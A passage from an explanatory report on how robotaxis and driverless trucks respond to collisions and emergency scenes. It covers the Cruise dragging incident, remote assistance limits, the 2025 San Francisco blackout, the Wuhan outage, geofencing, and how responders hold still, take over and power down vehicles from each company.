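| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggered another stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact with a person. After a side impact, the car would pull over to the edge of the road, a response called an "outermost lane stop". The system determined where the car had been hit from where it had last tracked a nearby object. The lidar detected little of the woman except a raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the system recorded a side impact.

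Even then, the car should not have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system rejected its stopping place. If the system had located the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

According to the Exponent analysis that Cruise published, the system treated anything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person, but it got the location wrong. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have fixed this error. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, and the system briefly detected them without identifying or tracking them. The car finally stopped because her body was making a wheel slip. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

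Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicles and said that the car would have remained stationary with new collision-detection software. The company estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such collisions would be rare for any one car, but a large fleet could have several. A fault that caused one every 10 million miles would cause about six over the 61.5 million miles that the California State Assembly paper counts for Waymo.

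Koopman wanted a change that would work even if the software misdiagnosed the crash. He thought a car that has hit someone should wait for a person to check before it moves. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that such a wait could have prevented the dragging entirely. The timeline supports this, since the car waited a twentieth of a second and remote staff, some of whom had seen the woman on the hood, were watching within five seconds.

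Waiting a few seconds after an impact would add almost nothing to road obstruction, because the long delays in San Francisco came from cars that stood still for minutes. Cruise was already under heavy criticism for cars that blocked the road, and Koopman suspects that this pressure encouraged the company to make its cars clear the lane quickly. If he is right, complaints about obstruction may have helped produce a more dangerous response to collisions.

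Zoox later had a similar problem at low speed. In May 2025, a person on an electric scooter hit one of its stationary robotaxis in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of someone lying right next to a vehicle that was stopped or barely moving. Zoox paused its driverless service and recalled 270 vehicles. It also said it had a separate system for detecting impacts and alerting remote staff, but an alert alone does not keep a vehicle stopped. It is unclear from the filing whether the system sent an alert before the robotaxi moved.

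Tesla's stated design is now closest to what Koopman recommends. After a collision, its robotaxi is meant to stop, park and turn off autonomous mode "where possible", then stay still until responders or Tesla's team have finished at the scene. Waymo says its car brakes to a full stop and immediately alerts staff, but doesn't say what has to happen before it moves again.

### When stopping in the lane is the wrong choice

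On an ordinary road, stopping in the lane is a reasonable default for a car that can't reliably determine what to do. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and drivers behind it can see its hazard lights and go around. The usual downsides are a delay and some risk of a rear-end collision.

The same stop can do much more harm in front of an ambulance, because it delays help for someone who is waiting for it. Ambulances and fire engines are wide, and their drivers often use the opposite lane because their own is full. A robotaxi that stops there may block the only gap left, as the Cruise car beside the garbage truck did in April 2022.

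To tell these situations apart, a planner needs to determine whether a fire engine would fit in the room left beside the car. Lidar and a good map can provide most of that information. The planner also needs to track what the emergency vehicle does after the robotaxi stops. If a fire engine has halted facing the robotaxi with its siren still on, its crew is probably waiting for the robotaxi to move. Detecting this over a few seconds should be easier than predicting the engine's route, which the programs in the study by Zhu and colleagues did poorly.

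The planner must also identify where else the car could go, and the acceptable places should change with the emergency. Avoiding private driveways is sensible during a traffic stop, but on Roanoke Street in 2023 the ladder truck's crew wanted the Waymo to pull into one. Whether the car may reverse should also depend on the emergency. Zoox's vehicle can drive equally well in either direction, yet in Las Vegas it backed out only with a remote employee's guidance. Reversing without that guidance would save time, but the software should do it only if it can rule out a firefighter or a hose behind the car.

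A possible collision with a person should override all of this, even if an ambulance is waiting behind the car, because the ambulance may well have come for that person. When responders reached the Cruise car eight minutes after the crash, they asked the remote staff to keep it where it was while they freed the woman underneath.

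## Reaching the operator: hotlines, remote assistance and geofences

When responders reached the Cruise car in October 2023, they relied on the company's remote staff to keep it from moving. When a driverless car reacts wrongly, contacting the operator is still usually the next step. Whether that works depends on how quickly someone answers and what that person can make the car do.

### From the responder to the car

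A responder's request to move a car goes through several stages. The responder reaches the operator by calling a hotline, scanning a QR code on the car or talking through the car's microphone and speakers. An employee finds the right car in the fleet and works out what the responder wants. The employee then sends a suggestion or command over a wireless link, and the car's software checks it against sensor data. If any stage fails, the car stays where it is, and the responder often can't tell which one failed.

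Tesla asks callers for their name, agency and badge number, the car's licence plate or identification number, and the location. The line inside the car should be quicker, because the operator presumably knows which car the call is coming from. When Tesla's robotaxi detects a traffic stop, it rolls down its front windows and opens that line. If the line doesn't open, a responder can touch a support icon on one of the screens.

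The response to a shooting in Austin on March 1, 2026 included one of the few successful requests to an operator whose timing is public. A Waymo was blocking an ambulance, and about 30 seconds into a bystander's video, a police officer reached the car and scanned the QR code on its side. According to Axios, he could get in about 30 seconds later. He then needed nearly a minute, while communicating with Waymo, to switch off autonomous driving and move the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes. The officer had followed the company's training guide and somebody had answered promptly, but the ambulance still had to look for another route.

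San Francisco's firefighters try to direct a driverless car with hand signals before they contact the company that operates it, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). If the company's representative can't reposition the car remotely, the company may then release the controls to the firefighters. The crew has to wait through each failed attempt.

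### What remote staff can do at each company

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies to ask what their remote staff do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave one of the firmest answers when it said its staff cannot drive a truck remotely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). The table combines the seven companies' replies with the emergency guides that Tesla, Waymo and Zoox publish.

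| Company | What remote staff can do | What the vehicle does if it loses contact |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path; direct the vehicle to move or stop at an emergency scene | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
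| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Hold the car, unlock doors, restart systems, change the destination, nudge the car, grant access to the controls, drive remotely at up to 10 mph | Flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over |
| Waymo | Confirm a hold, unlock doors, suggest a path, authorise manual mode | Keeps driving until it finds a place to pull over |
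| Zoox | Suggest a path, turn off autonomous mode | Can pull over without help |

Tesla's letter explains how staff can move a car remotely, which its emergency plan leaves vague. They can move the car a short way forwards or backwards at low speed, which would be enough to free a trapped hose, and can drive it as a last resort. They may take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and only after checks on the connection and the car's condition. The automated driving system must also grant access, so remote driving may not be available if that system has failed.

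Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but only to move it onto the shoulder of a fast road from the adjacent lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. The tool was not meant for narrow city streets like those where Waymo cars have blocked fire engines.

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The same check could also block correct advice at an emergency, where the right move may be one that the software normally treats as dangerous or illegal, such as mounting a pavement or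 driving the wrong way down a closed road.

Markey's office also criticised the transmission delay between vehicles and staff, which averaged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way. It singled out Waymo, which has about half of its remote assistants in the Philippines. Waymo's median delay is 250 milliseconds from its overseas centres and 150 from its American ones. Such delays matter for remote driving, where a person has to react to live video, but an extra tenth of a second is trivial to a firefighter who spends minutes on hold trying to get a parked car moved.

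All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, which is the more important gap in their replies. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how many staff a fleet needs in an emergency. On March 31, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate.

### When contact fails

A car can lose contact with its operator because a mobile network is down, an operations centre has failed, or everybody at the centre is busy. Companies have planned most visibly for the first two. Waymo has four centres and Zoox has several, and both companies can transfer work if a centre fails. If a car loses its connection, most of the companies intend it to pull over or stop somewhere safe.

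Pulling over is a sensible response, but it may leave responders with a car they can't control remotely. They will probably lose the in-car line and everything in the middle column of the table. Under Tesla's plan, they should phone if the in-car line fails, but a phone call can't restore the car's connection.

Rapidly flashing warning lights on a Tesla normally mean that autonomous mode is off, but according to the company's plan, a car with connection trouble also flashes them rapidly while it tries to pull over. A responder could therefore see the signal for "safe to approach" on a car that is still driving itself.

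A connection to staff who are too busy to answer can be worse than no connection. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers "for whatever reason", so a truck makes the same safe manoeuvre after an unanswered request as after a lost connection. But Waymo's cars waited for an answer when they were unsure whether to cross an intersection, and hundreds of them were on the road in San Francisco when answers slowed down in December 2025.

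### The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco that Saturday, and some traffic lights were out by noon. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, a precaution from the company's early deployment. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

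The first documented obstruction of a fire crew came at 2:20 p.m., when the first unit to reach the substation found a Waymo in the way. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in. The obstruction was unrelated to a long queue for help. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic signals in those early hours.

At about 5 p.m., the requests for confirmation surged. Remote assistants took longer to answer, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for a reply. According to SFMTA, dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near Natoma and 7th Streets at 5:14, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. Staff first called Waymo's hotline about that car at 5:28, and called again at 5:55 to ask when the company's field team would arrive.

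Meanwhile, a fire had broken out near Grant Avenue. At 5:32 and again at 5:37, the city messaged the robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo was blocking Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street and a fire unit could not get past. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatch centre was handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. California has since required operators to answer within 30 seconds.

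According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency management director said at a March 2026 hearing that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's leadership himself and got through almost immediately. Lurie also had to step in on June 8, 2025, after dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response. The hotline had therefore failed before the blackout, and a city can't depend on its mayor to get cars moved.

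Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began sending cars to park or return to their depots. It had not done so sooner partly because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, and partly because the power company had underestimated how long it would take to restore electricity. Even after the suspension, reports of stuck vehicles to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., presumably in part because cars returning to their depots still had to cross dark intersections.

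Waymo (2026) said in a filing with the CPUC that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so some later accounts were wrong to report about 1,500 stalled vehicles.

After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicle in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA. City records include at least four cases of responders moving stuck cars, while Waymo knew of two.

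Waymo said the 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic delays and do not measure its effect on the roads. Some of the retrieved cars were also parked out of the way. The city said its own count of 42 incidents, compared with six the previous Saturday, was too low because staff were too busy to write reports. The total delay is unknown because Waymo has not disclosed how long its cars blocked traffic.

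Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had given hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

The alert and the regional marking should help a great deal in another blackout. They would help less in an emergency that disrupted the cars for a different reason, such as an earthquake that blocked streets with debris. Philip Koopman called the stoppage a failure of operational management, according to Fortune (2025). Fixing that requires a plan for when too few people are available, whatever the cause. Waymo declined to tell the hearing when it would expand its capacity to respond.

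### How long 70 agents would need

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time in February 2026. A rough calculation shows how they could fall behind. Suppose all 1,593 stops happened at once, each needed two minutes of one assistant's time, and all 70 assistants were free. They would need about 45 minutes to clear the stops (1,593 × 2 ÷ 70 = 45.5).

None of these assumptions is a measurement. Two minutes is the shortest stop the CPUC counts, and nobody has published how long an agent took to deal with one. Waymo says a typical exchange lasts only seconds. If each took 20 seconds, 70 agents could clear the queue in under eight minutes. But those agents were serving every city where Waymo operates. If only half were available for San Francisco, clearing the queue would take 91 minutes instead of 45.

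The stops averaged about 145 an hour over the 11 hours. At two minutes per request, 70 agents can handle 2,100 an hour, so they would have coped easily if the stops had come evenly. Whether they could keep up therefore depended on the size of the peak, which Waymo has not published. The workload was also larger than the number of stops, because requests that staff answered in under two minutes did not count as stops.

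If Waymo's planned fivefold expansion brought five times as many stops, the same 70 agents would need nearly four hours to clear them, under the same assumptions. Waymo says its cars send fewer help requests per mile as the software improves, and it will adjust its staffing. But a lower average doesn't help much if thousands of cars encounter the same unfamiliar problem in the same hour.

Soon after the blackout, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor queue handling might have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff dealt with them mattered. If a system treats each car separately, staff may spend time on a blocked car while the car in front of it waits further down the list.

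Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed its hotline for first responders as well as its remote assistance. The company counts the team that deals with police and firefighters among its 70 agents. Keeping some staff for the hotline alone would help prevent such delays, since the cars will send the most requests when dispatchers have the most reason to call.

Zoox also told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if the staff become overloaded. This works best while the cars can still reach a depot or a parking space.

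### The grass fire near Redwood City

An incident on August 30, 2025 shows that remote assistance can fail even when only one car needs help. Just before 5 p.m., a burning car set fire to the grass beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, and the California Highway Patrol closed the freeway in both directions. Officers turned the stranded southbound drivers around and escorted them the wrong way along the freeway to an exit. One of the stranded vehicles was a Waymo with a passenger in the back.

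The Waymo first tried to continue south, according to The Almanac. It pulled onto the shoulder, apparently to get round the queue, then had to reverse because the cars ahead were turning back. Remote assistance could not get it out. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* reports that a Waymo employee eventually called 911 and asked for officers at the scene to drive the car away and find transport for the passenger.

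A Highway Patrol officer then called Waymo, got authorisation to drive the car, and took it off the freeway to a car park. Getting access to the car and moving it took about 30 minutes, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.

The human drivers could follow the officers because they understood that the police had suspended the normal rules. Waymo's software would presumably have rejected a wrong-way route along a freeway, even if a remote assistant had clearly explained the situation. Rejecting such a route is almost always right, so loosening the check would be dangerous. A better approach might be a temporary exception only for roads the police have confirmed are closed.

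The passenger was near a fire and had no way to drive the car. A remote assistant who can't get a car away from a fire needs to recognise this early and call for help, because every failed attempt uses time the passenger may need to get out.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Wuhan, China, had a mass robotaxi stoppage three months after San Francisco's. Police began receiving reports of cars blocking the roads at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that at least 100 were affected, based on a traffic officer's account. Police and company staff had to go out to the cars.

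Police said nobody was injured. The doors could be opened from inside, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, GDN Online reported. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that other passengers waited for hours and that videos appeared to show some of the stopped cars had been hit from behind by other vehicles. ForkLog (2026) quoted an account of one passenger who needed 30 minutes to reach a customer representative.

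Police blamed a "system failure" while they were still investigating, which could mean a fault in the cars' software, in Baidu's servers or in the connection between them. If the servers or the connection failed, remote staff may have been unable to move any of the cars, and hiring more staff would not have helped. In San Francisco, by contrast, most of the cars started moving again by themselves.

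China's authorities responded more forcefully than California's. They suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also affected Baidu's competitors.

### How an emergency geofence works

When an operator receives an emergency geofence message, it marks the area as closed in its fleet software. Each car then has to receive the change and plan a new route.

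For a geofence, Tesla asks for the caller's name, agency, badge number and phone number, the reason for the closure, its expected length, and its longitude and latitude. A dispatcher can probably get the coordinates from a computer, but a firefighter at the kerb may know only the address. Tesla's plan is also inconsistent about whom to call. One passage directs geofence requests to its first responder line, and another through roadside assistance.

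By default, Tesla then blocks its service within 1,000 feet of the location for about an hour. The caller can set a different duration or ask for an extension.

A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 37 feet a second, so it can get from the edge of a circle of that size to the centre in about 27 seconds. California gives operators two minutes to instruct their fleets after they receive an emergency geofence message. In that time, the same car could travel 4,400 feet, so it could start more than half a mile outside the circle and still reach the scene.

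That is the worst case, in which the car heads straight for the emergency, hits no red lights and the operator takes the full two minutes. But even in slower traffic, any car averaging more than about 6 mph would cover the 1,000 feet before the two minutes were up. A larger circle would give more warning but would also close more streets to robotaxis.

Sending the message earlier would help without closing more streets. At the Grant Avenue fire, San Francisco sent its first message the same minute it dispatched firefighters, and the first unit took four minutes to arrive. An operator that met the two-minute limit would have instructed its cars before the crew got there. At the substation, the crew arrived in two minutes, so even an immediate message would have left no time to spare.

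An automatic feed from the dispatch computer could make such early messages routine. Tesla's plan relies on a phone call and does not mention a feed, although, according to the plan, the cars can follow public safety alerts about severe weather. SFCTA is working with its counterpart in Contra Costa County to use a federal grant to improve communication between cities and operators, which could include such a feed.

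The disruption looks manageable even if a feed closed streets for every false alarm. San Francisco's fire department handles an average of 507 calls a day. If each call closed a circle with a 1,000-foot radius for an hour, about 21 circles would be active at a time. Without overlap, they would cover roughly 2.4 square miles, or 5% of the city. The share would be higher downtown, where both calls and robotaxis probably cluster, but the feed could leave out minor calls.

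Even a prompt geofence has limits. A geofence around a fire doesn't keep vehicles off the route to it, so it might not have helped the ambulance that was heading to Natoma Street when it met a Waymo. It may not have helped on Grant Avenue either, because the Waymo there might already have been stuck when the city sent its first message. SFMTA's account doesn't establish whether it was.

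## Taking over, immobilising and powering down a vehicle by hand

A geofence can't move a robotaxi that has already stopped in front of a fire engine. If remote staff can't move it either, someone at the scene has to hold it still, drive it away or cut its power, and the right method depends on the model. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 first responder interaction plans, in which operators explain how to approach, stop, move and power down their vehicles. Torc Robotics, a truck developer owned by Daimler Truck, has two plans, one for "2023" and another for "2024 and newer".

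### Seven plans compared

Waymo, Tesla and Zoox each have a plan for first responders dealing with their robotaxis, and Motional (2026) has one for the Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars it runs in Nevada. Torc Robotics' *First Responder Quick Reference* (2026), Kodiak's *First Responder Interaction Plan* and PlusAI's *First Responder Interaction Plan* cover self-driving trucks. PlusAI still has a trained driver in every truck, and Torc keeps support staff in the cab or close by.

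| Vehicle and date of plan | Keeping it still without the operator's help | Taking the controls | Cutting the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Jaguar, March 2025 | Open a door and keep it open; chock the wheels | Waymo has to authorise manual mode | Cut two 12-volt cables under the hood; turn a key under the rear seat to disconnect the high voltage |
| Tesla Model Y, April 2026 | Box it in; chock the wheels; keep a door open | Tesla has to grant access | Cut the first responder loop, then the low-voltage battery cables |
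| Zoox robotaxi, September 2025 | Chock the wheels | No controls to take | Zoox staff only, unless an airbag has deployed |
| Motional IONIQ 5, 2026 | Chock the wheels; press a red button, if there is one | Pull the red button back up; turn a key to "M" | Press the ignition button or disconnect a 12-volt cable |
| Torc Robotics truck, July 2026 | Chock the wheels; press a yellow button; set the parking brakes | A qualified Torc driver should do it | Turn off the ignition and six battery switches |
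| Kodiak truck, version 1.0 | Turn off the "Clear to Launch Switch" | Not described | Use keys from a lockbox; Kodiak gives the code |
| PlusAI truck, undated | Press a pedal, turn the wheel or press a red switch | Someone with a commercial driving licence should do it | Remove the ignition key |

All three trucks have a switch that turns off the automated driving system, and so do some of Motional's cars. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox don't describe one. One likely reason is that their passengers could press it in moving traffic, while a driverless truck normally has nobody in the cab.

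Waymo once relied more on controls inside the vehicle. In 2019, responders put its Chrysler Pacifica minivans into manual mode by pressing a combination of buttons, according to 9to5Google (2019). On the Jaguar, the equivalent buttons only start a call.

### Holding a vehicle still

Waymo says the Jaguar can't drive itself if an airbag has deployed, a door is open, the car is in Park, or the parking brake is on. In autonomous mode, responders can't use the gear selector or the brake switch, so in practice they have to open a door. Waymo wants at least one door kept open until someone has turned the car off or cut its 12-volt supply.

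Tesla tells responders to ask its staff to immobilise the car, then to "cage" it with obstacles that its cameras can see, chock the wheels, and open a door. Unbuckling a passenger's seat belt also makes the car park and leave autonomous mode. Tesla recommends blocking the door open so that the car doesn't re-enter autonomous mode. Elsewhere in the same plan, Tesla says that only its representatives can turn autonomous mode back on, which would make blocking the door unnecessary, but responders should still block it as a precaution.

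An open door keeps a vehicle stationary only if a sensor registers it and the software responds correctly. A chock doesn't depend on software, but people normally use chocks to stop a vehicle from rolling, and a car under power might climb over one. Using both is sensible because if one fails, the other may still hold the vehicle.

The order of steps also matters, because placing a chock means crouching beside a wheel that may turn. Zoox warns responders about "automated rotating parts" at this step, and Tesla has them cage the car before they chock it. Torc's July 2026 card puts the chocks before the yellow override button, even though responders have to open the driver's door to get the chocks from their compartment, which already brings them close to the button on top of the dashboard. Torc Robotics' *First Responder Quick Reference* (2023) started with the button. The earlier order seems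 safer, and Torc gives no reason for the change.

Kodiak tells responders to stay on the passenger side, where the truck shields them from traffic. But the switch that immobilises the truck and the lockbox with the keys are both on the driver's side. On a right-hand shoulder, an officer who can't reach Kodiak by phone would have to walk round to the side where traffic is passing at highway speed.

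Responders also need to know whether the automated driving system is on before they get close, and the outside lights can mislead them. Flashing amber beacons on a Kodiak truck mean that it is immobilised, but a flashing amber light on a PlusAI truck's sensor pod means that the automated driving system is engaged. A state trooper who had learned only one company's signal could misread the other's. This is less dangerous for now because PlusAI's trucks have drivers on board.

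The Jaguar's hazard lights come on when it has pulled over, when the parking brake is on, or when it has been stopped for a long time, but none of these proves that it has left autonomous mode. On a Tesla, the speed at which the hazard lights flash matters. Tesla also tells responders to look at the touchscreen, but its documents differ on what they will see there. The main plan describes the words "SELF-DRIVING" in blue, while an attached sheet describes a blue steering-wheel icon.

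### Taking the controls

An officer who wants to drive a Jaguar or a Tesla Model Y out of the way must first get the company's permission through the hotline or the in-car line. On a Tesla, the officer shows identification to a camera on the pillar between the doors. Once staff grant access, the officer presses the brake pedal to wake the car, then chooses a gear on the touchscreen or an overhead panel. Tesla recommends that responders learn the controls beforehand. Nobody can drive the car if its airbags have deployed.

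Responders can follow Motional's procedure without permission if its staff are unavailable, but it is easy to get wrong. Pressing the red button between the front seats turns off autonomous mode. To drive the car, a responder must then pull the button back up and turn a key switch to "M", for manual. The steering wheel and pedals won't move while the switch is at "AD", the driverless position. Motional also notes that not every vehicle has the red button, so a responder could lose time looking for one.

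PlusAI prefers the opposite method, in which pressing the brake or accelerator, or turning the steering wheel, makes its system hand over control. Pressing the same pedal therefore takes over a PlusAI truck, wakes a Tesla whose controls the company has released, and does nothing in a Motional car set to "AD".

Responders need more than access to the cab to take over a truck. Torc wants one of its own qualified drivers to move the truck, and PlusAI asks for someone with a commercial licence, which many police officers and paramedics don't have. Kodiak says nobody should ever push its trucks off the road with another vehicle. If one of them blocks a freeway, responders may have to wait for a driver or a heavy tow truck even after they have switched off the automated driving system.

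A Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so if the software and the remote staff can't move it, nobody can drive it. Zoox began testing in Austin in about March 2026. Captain Matt McElearney of the Austin Fire Department told Axios (2026) that the city's working group had raised this problem with the company. "We need to have control of that product to get it off the roadways," he said. Zoox's plan allows responders to push the vehicle with another vehicle's bumper if no on-site staff are available, but this could damage its sensors.

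More vehicles without human controls are coming. By August, Zoox had a limited federal exemption that let it charge for rides in such vehicles, and it planned to extend its paid service to San Francisco, Austin and Miami, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Tesla also designed its Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals. The April 2026 version of Tesla's plan describes only the Model Y, so a crew still using it would have no instructions for the Cybercabs now registered in Texas.

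In March, a police officer in Austin needed an autonomous vehicle's steering wheel. NHTSA's Jonathan Morrison said in PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that an autonomous vehicle doesn't really need things like steering wheels. That is reasonable for ordinary driving, but it doesn't cover cases like the one in Austin.

### The Austin shooting of March 1, 2026

At 1:58 a.m., people began calling 911 about a shooting at a bar on West Sixth Street. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 others were injured. A Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger nearby came to a blocked road and tried to make a U-turn. It stopped across the street in front of an ambulance.

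The bystander's video gives the best available breakdown of how long a manual takeover takes. According to Axios, a police officer took about 30 seconds to arrive, 30 to get in and nearly 60 to switch off autonomous driving and move the car, so about three-quarters of the filmed delay came after he reached it. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes, so the car may have been in the way for up to a minute longer than the video shows.

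The officer spent part of his time explaining the emergency to a remote operator. He was heard saying that the car had to move because of an active shooter, according to ABC13's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*. A control that worked without a call might have saved most of the time he spent getting in and some of the final minute. It would not have shortened the wait for him to arrive, and a human driver could have used that time to back out of the way.

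This was also close to the best case, because the car was undamaged and Waymo answered far faster than it had during the San Francisco blackout.

Local officials said the delay did no serious harm. Robert Luckritz, head of Austin's emergency medical service, said more than 20 of its units responded and the first arrived within 57 seconds. "We don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes," he said, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*.

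The 57 seconds is weak evidence for that conclusion because it applies to the first crew, not the one the Waymo blocked. Commander Roger Patterson of the same service told council members in April that the car had blocked the ambulance about eight minutes after the first 911 call, The Austin Chronicle reported. One crew can't treat and carry 15 injured people, so the later ambulances mattered too. It is more reassuring that nobody has publicly identified a patient harmed by the delay.

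According to Landymore's *Immovable Object*, the service also said the officer had moved the car quickly "so ATCEMS units could proceed". That may be true of other ambulances, but the one in the video turned round and took another route.

Critics worried more about what the incident implied for the next emergency. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, called it "an unacceptable operational failure". He argued that if a company's system can't handle lights and sirens in a crisis, it should come off the road until the company proves that it can. Philip Koopman told Axios that people can "muddle through" new and uncertain situations, where machine learning performs worst.

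The officials and the critics could both be right. The ambulance had another route and an officer was free to deal with the car, so the delay may have done little harm. The same stop could have done much more harm if the street had only one way in or every officer had been busy. Lohr's remedy goes further than this one incident supports, but he is right that the outcome that night doesn't show that the system handles emergencies well.

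### Cutting the power

An electric robotaxi's low-voltage supply, at 12 or 16 volts, runs the locks and screens. It also holds closed the switches, called contactors, that connect the high-voltage battery to the rest of the car. In Tesla's and Zoox's vehicles, that battery is at about 400 volts. The contactors open if they lose low-voltage power, so a crew can isolate the battery by cutting a low-voltage wire, without touching the orange high-voltage cables.

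Tesla's first responder loop is a wire designed to be cut in an emergency. It is under the hood, with a second access point behind the fixed rear window on the right side. Responders cut the loop in two places and remove the piece between so that the ends can't touch again. To shut down everything, they also cut the negative cables to the low-voltage battery and wait two minutes. Cutting only the battery cables may not be enough, because the vehicle has more than one low-voltage supply.

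If the car has power, responders can open the hood from the touchscreen or ask Tesla to open it. If the car has no power, they can release the hood latches by connecting a portable battery to two wires behind a cover in the front bumper. This doesn't work on a locked car that still has low-voltage power. If Tesla doesn't answer and responders can't get to the touchscreen, they can break the rear window to reach the loop.

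On Waymo's Jaguar, responders cut two cables under the hood. One is the negative cable from the 12-volt battery, and the other connects that battery to a converter that makes 12-volt power from the high-voltage battery. If they left the second cable intact, the converter could keep powering the circuits they were trying to shut down. To disconnect the high-voltage battery, they lift the rear seat, remove a foam cover, turn a key anticlockwise and take it out.

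The Jaguar also has a second 12-volt battery in the trunk, electrically isolated from the first, which powers parts of the automated driving system. Waymo's two cuts don't include it, so some of the added equipment may stay live after the rest of the car has lost power. Waymo lets responders close the doors after making the cuts under the hood, so it evidently considers those cuts enough to stop the car from driving. A crew cutting into the back of the car should still assume there is live wiring there.

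Responders may need Waymo's help to get to that battery. The company tells them to open the hood, trunk and all doors before cutting the 12-volt supply, because the electric trunk latch won't work without power. But the latch also doesn't work in autonomous mode, and only Waymo can authorise manual mode. A crew that can't reach the company would therefore have to force the trunk open or cut the power with it still shut.

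Zoox gives responders no way to disconnect either the high-voltage or the low-voltage supply. If an airbag deploys, small explosive charges cut the high-voltage connection within five seconds. After a milder crash, Zoox's staff have to disconnect it, remotely or on the spot. The low-voltage system stays on after a crash until damage stops it or its batteries run down. This helps trapped passengers by keeping the powered doors and voice link working for about five minutes, but a firefighter who sees smoke and can't contact Zoox has no way to shut off the power.

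The trucks are simpler in some respects. Torc's runs on diesel and has no high-voltage battery, but it has several 12-volt batteries, and responders have to turn six switches, two under the driver's steps and four behind the cab. The parking brakes on these trucks work without electricity. Pulling the red and yellow knobs releases air pressure, and springs clamp the brakes on.

### Moving a vehicle that has no power

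Cutting the power makes an electric robotaxi safer to work on but harder to move. Releasing the Jaguar's parking brake and using Tesla's Tow Mode both require low-voltage power, so responders generally can't roll a car on its own wheels once they have fully shut it down.

Dragging a Model Y is also unsafe, because its rear motor generates electricity when the wheels turn, even if the car is off. Tesla warns that this can overheat the motor and, in rare cases, start a fire. It also warns that pushing the car in the wrong mode may risk electric shock if parts are exposed, even after someone has cut the loop. In Tow Mode, the wheels may turn for less than 30 feet at under 3 mph, which is enough to winch the car onto a flatbed or clear a lane.

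If a crash deploys a Tesla Model Y's airbags, the car cuts its high-voltage power, and responders have to turn on Tow Mode before they can push it. Tow Mode needs low-voltage power, which the crash may also have cut off. Tesla advises against reconnecting low-voltage power after an accident because doing so could start an electrical fire. If that power is out, the crew needs a truck with wheel dollies or skates, which are low platforms that go under the tyres.

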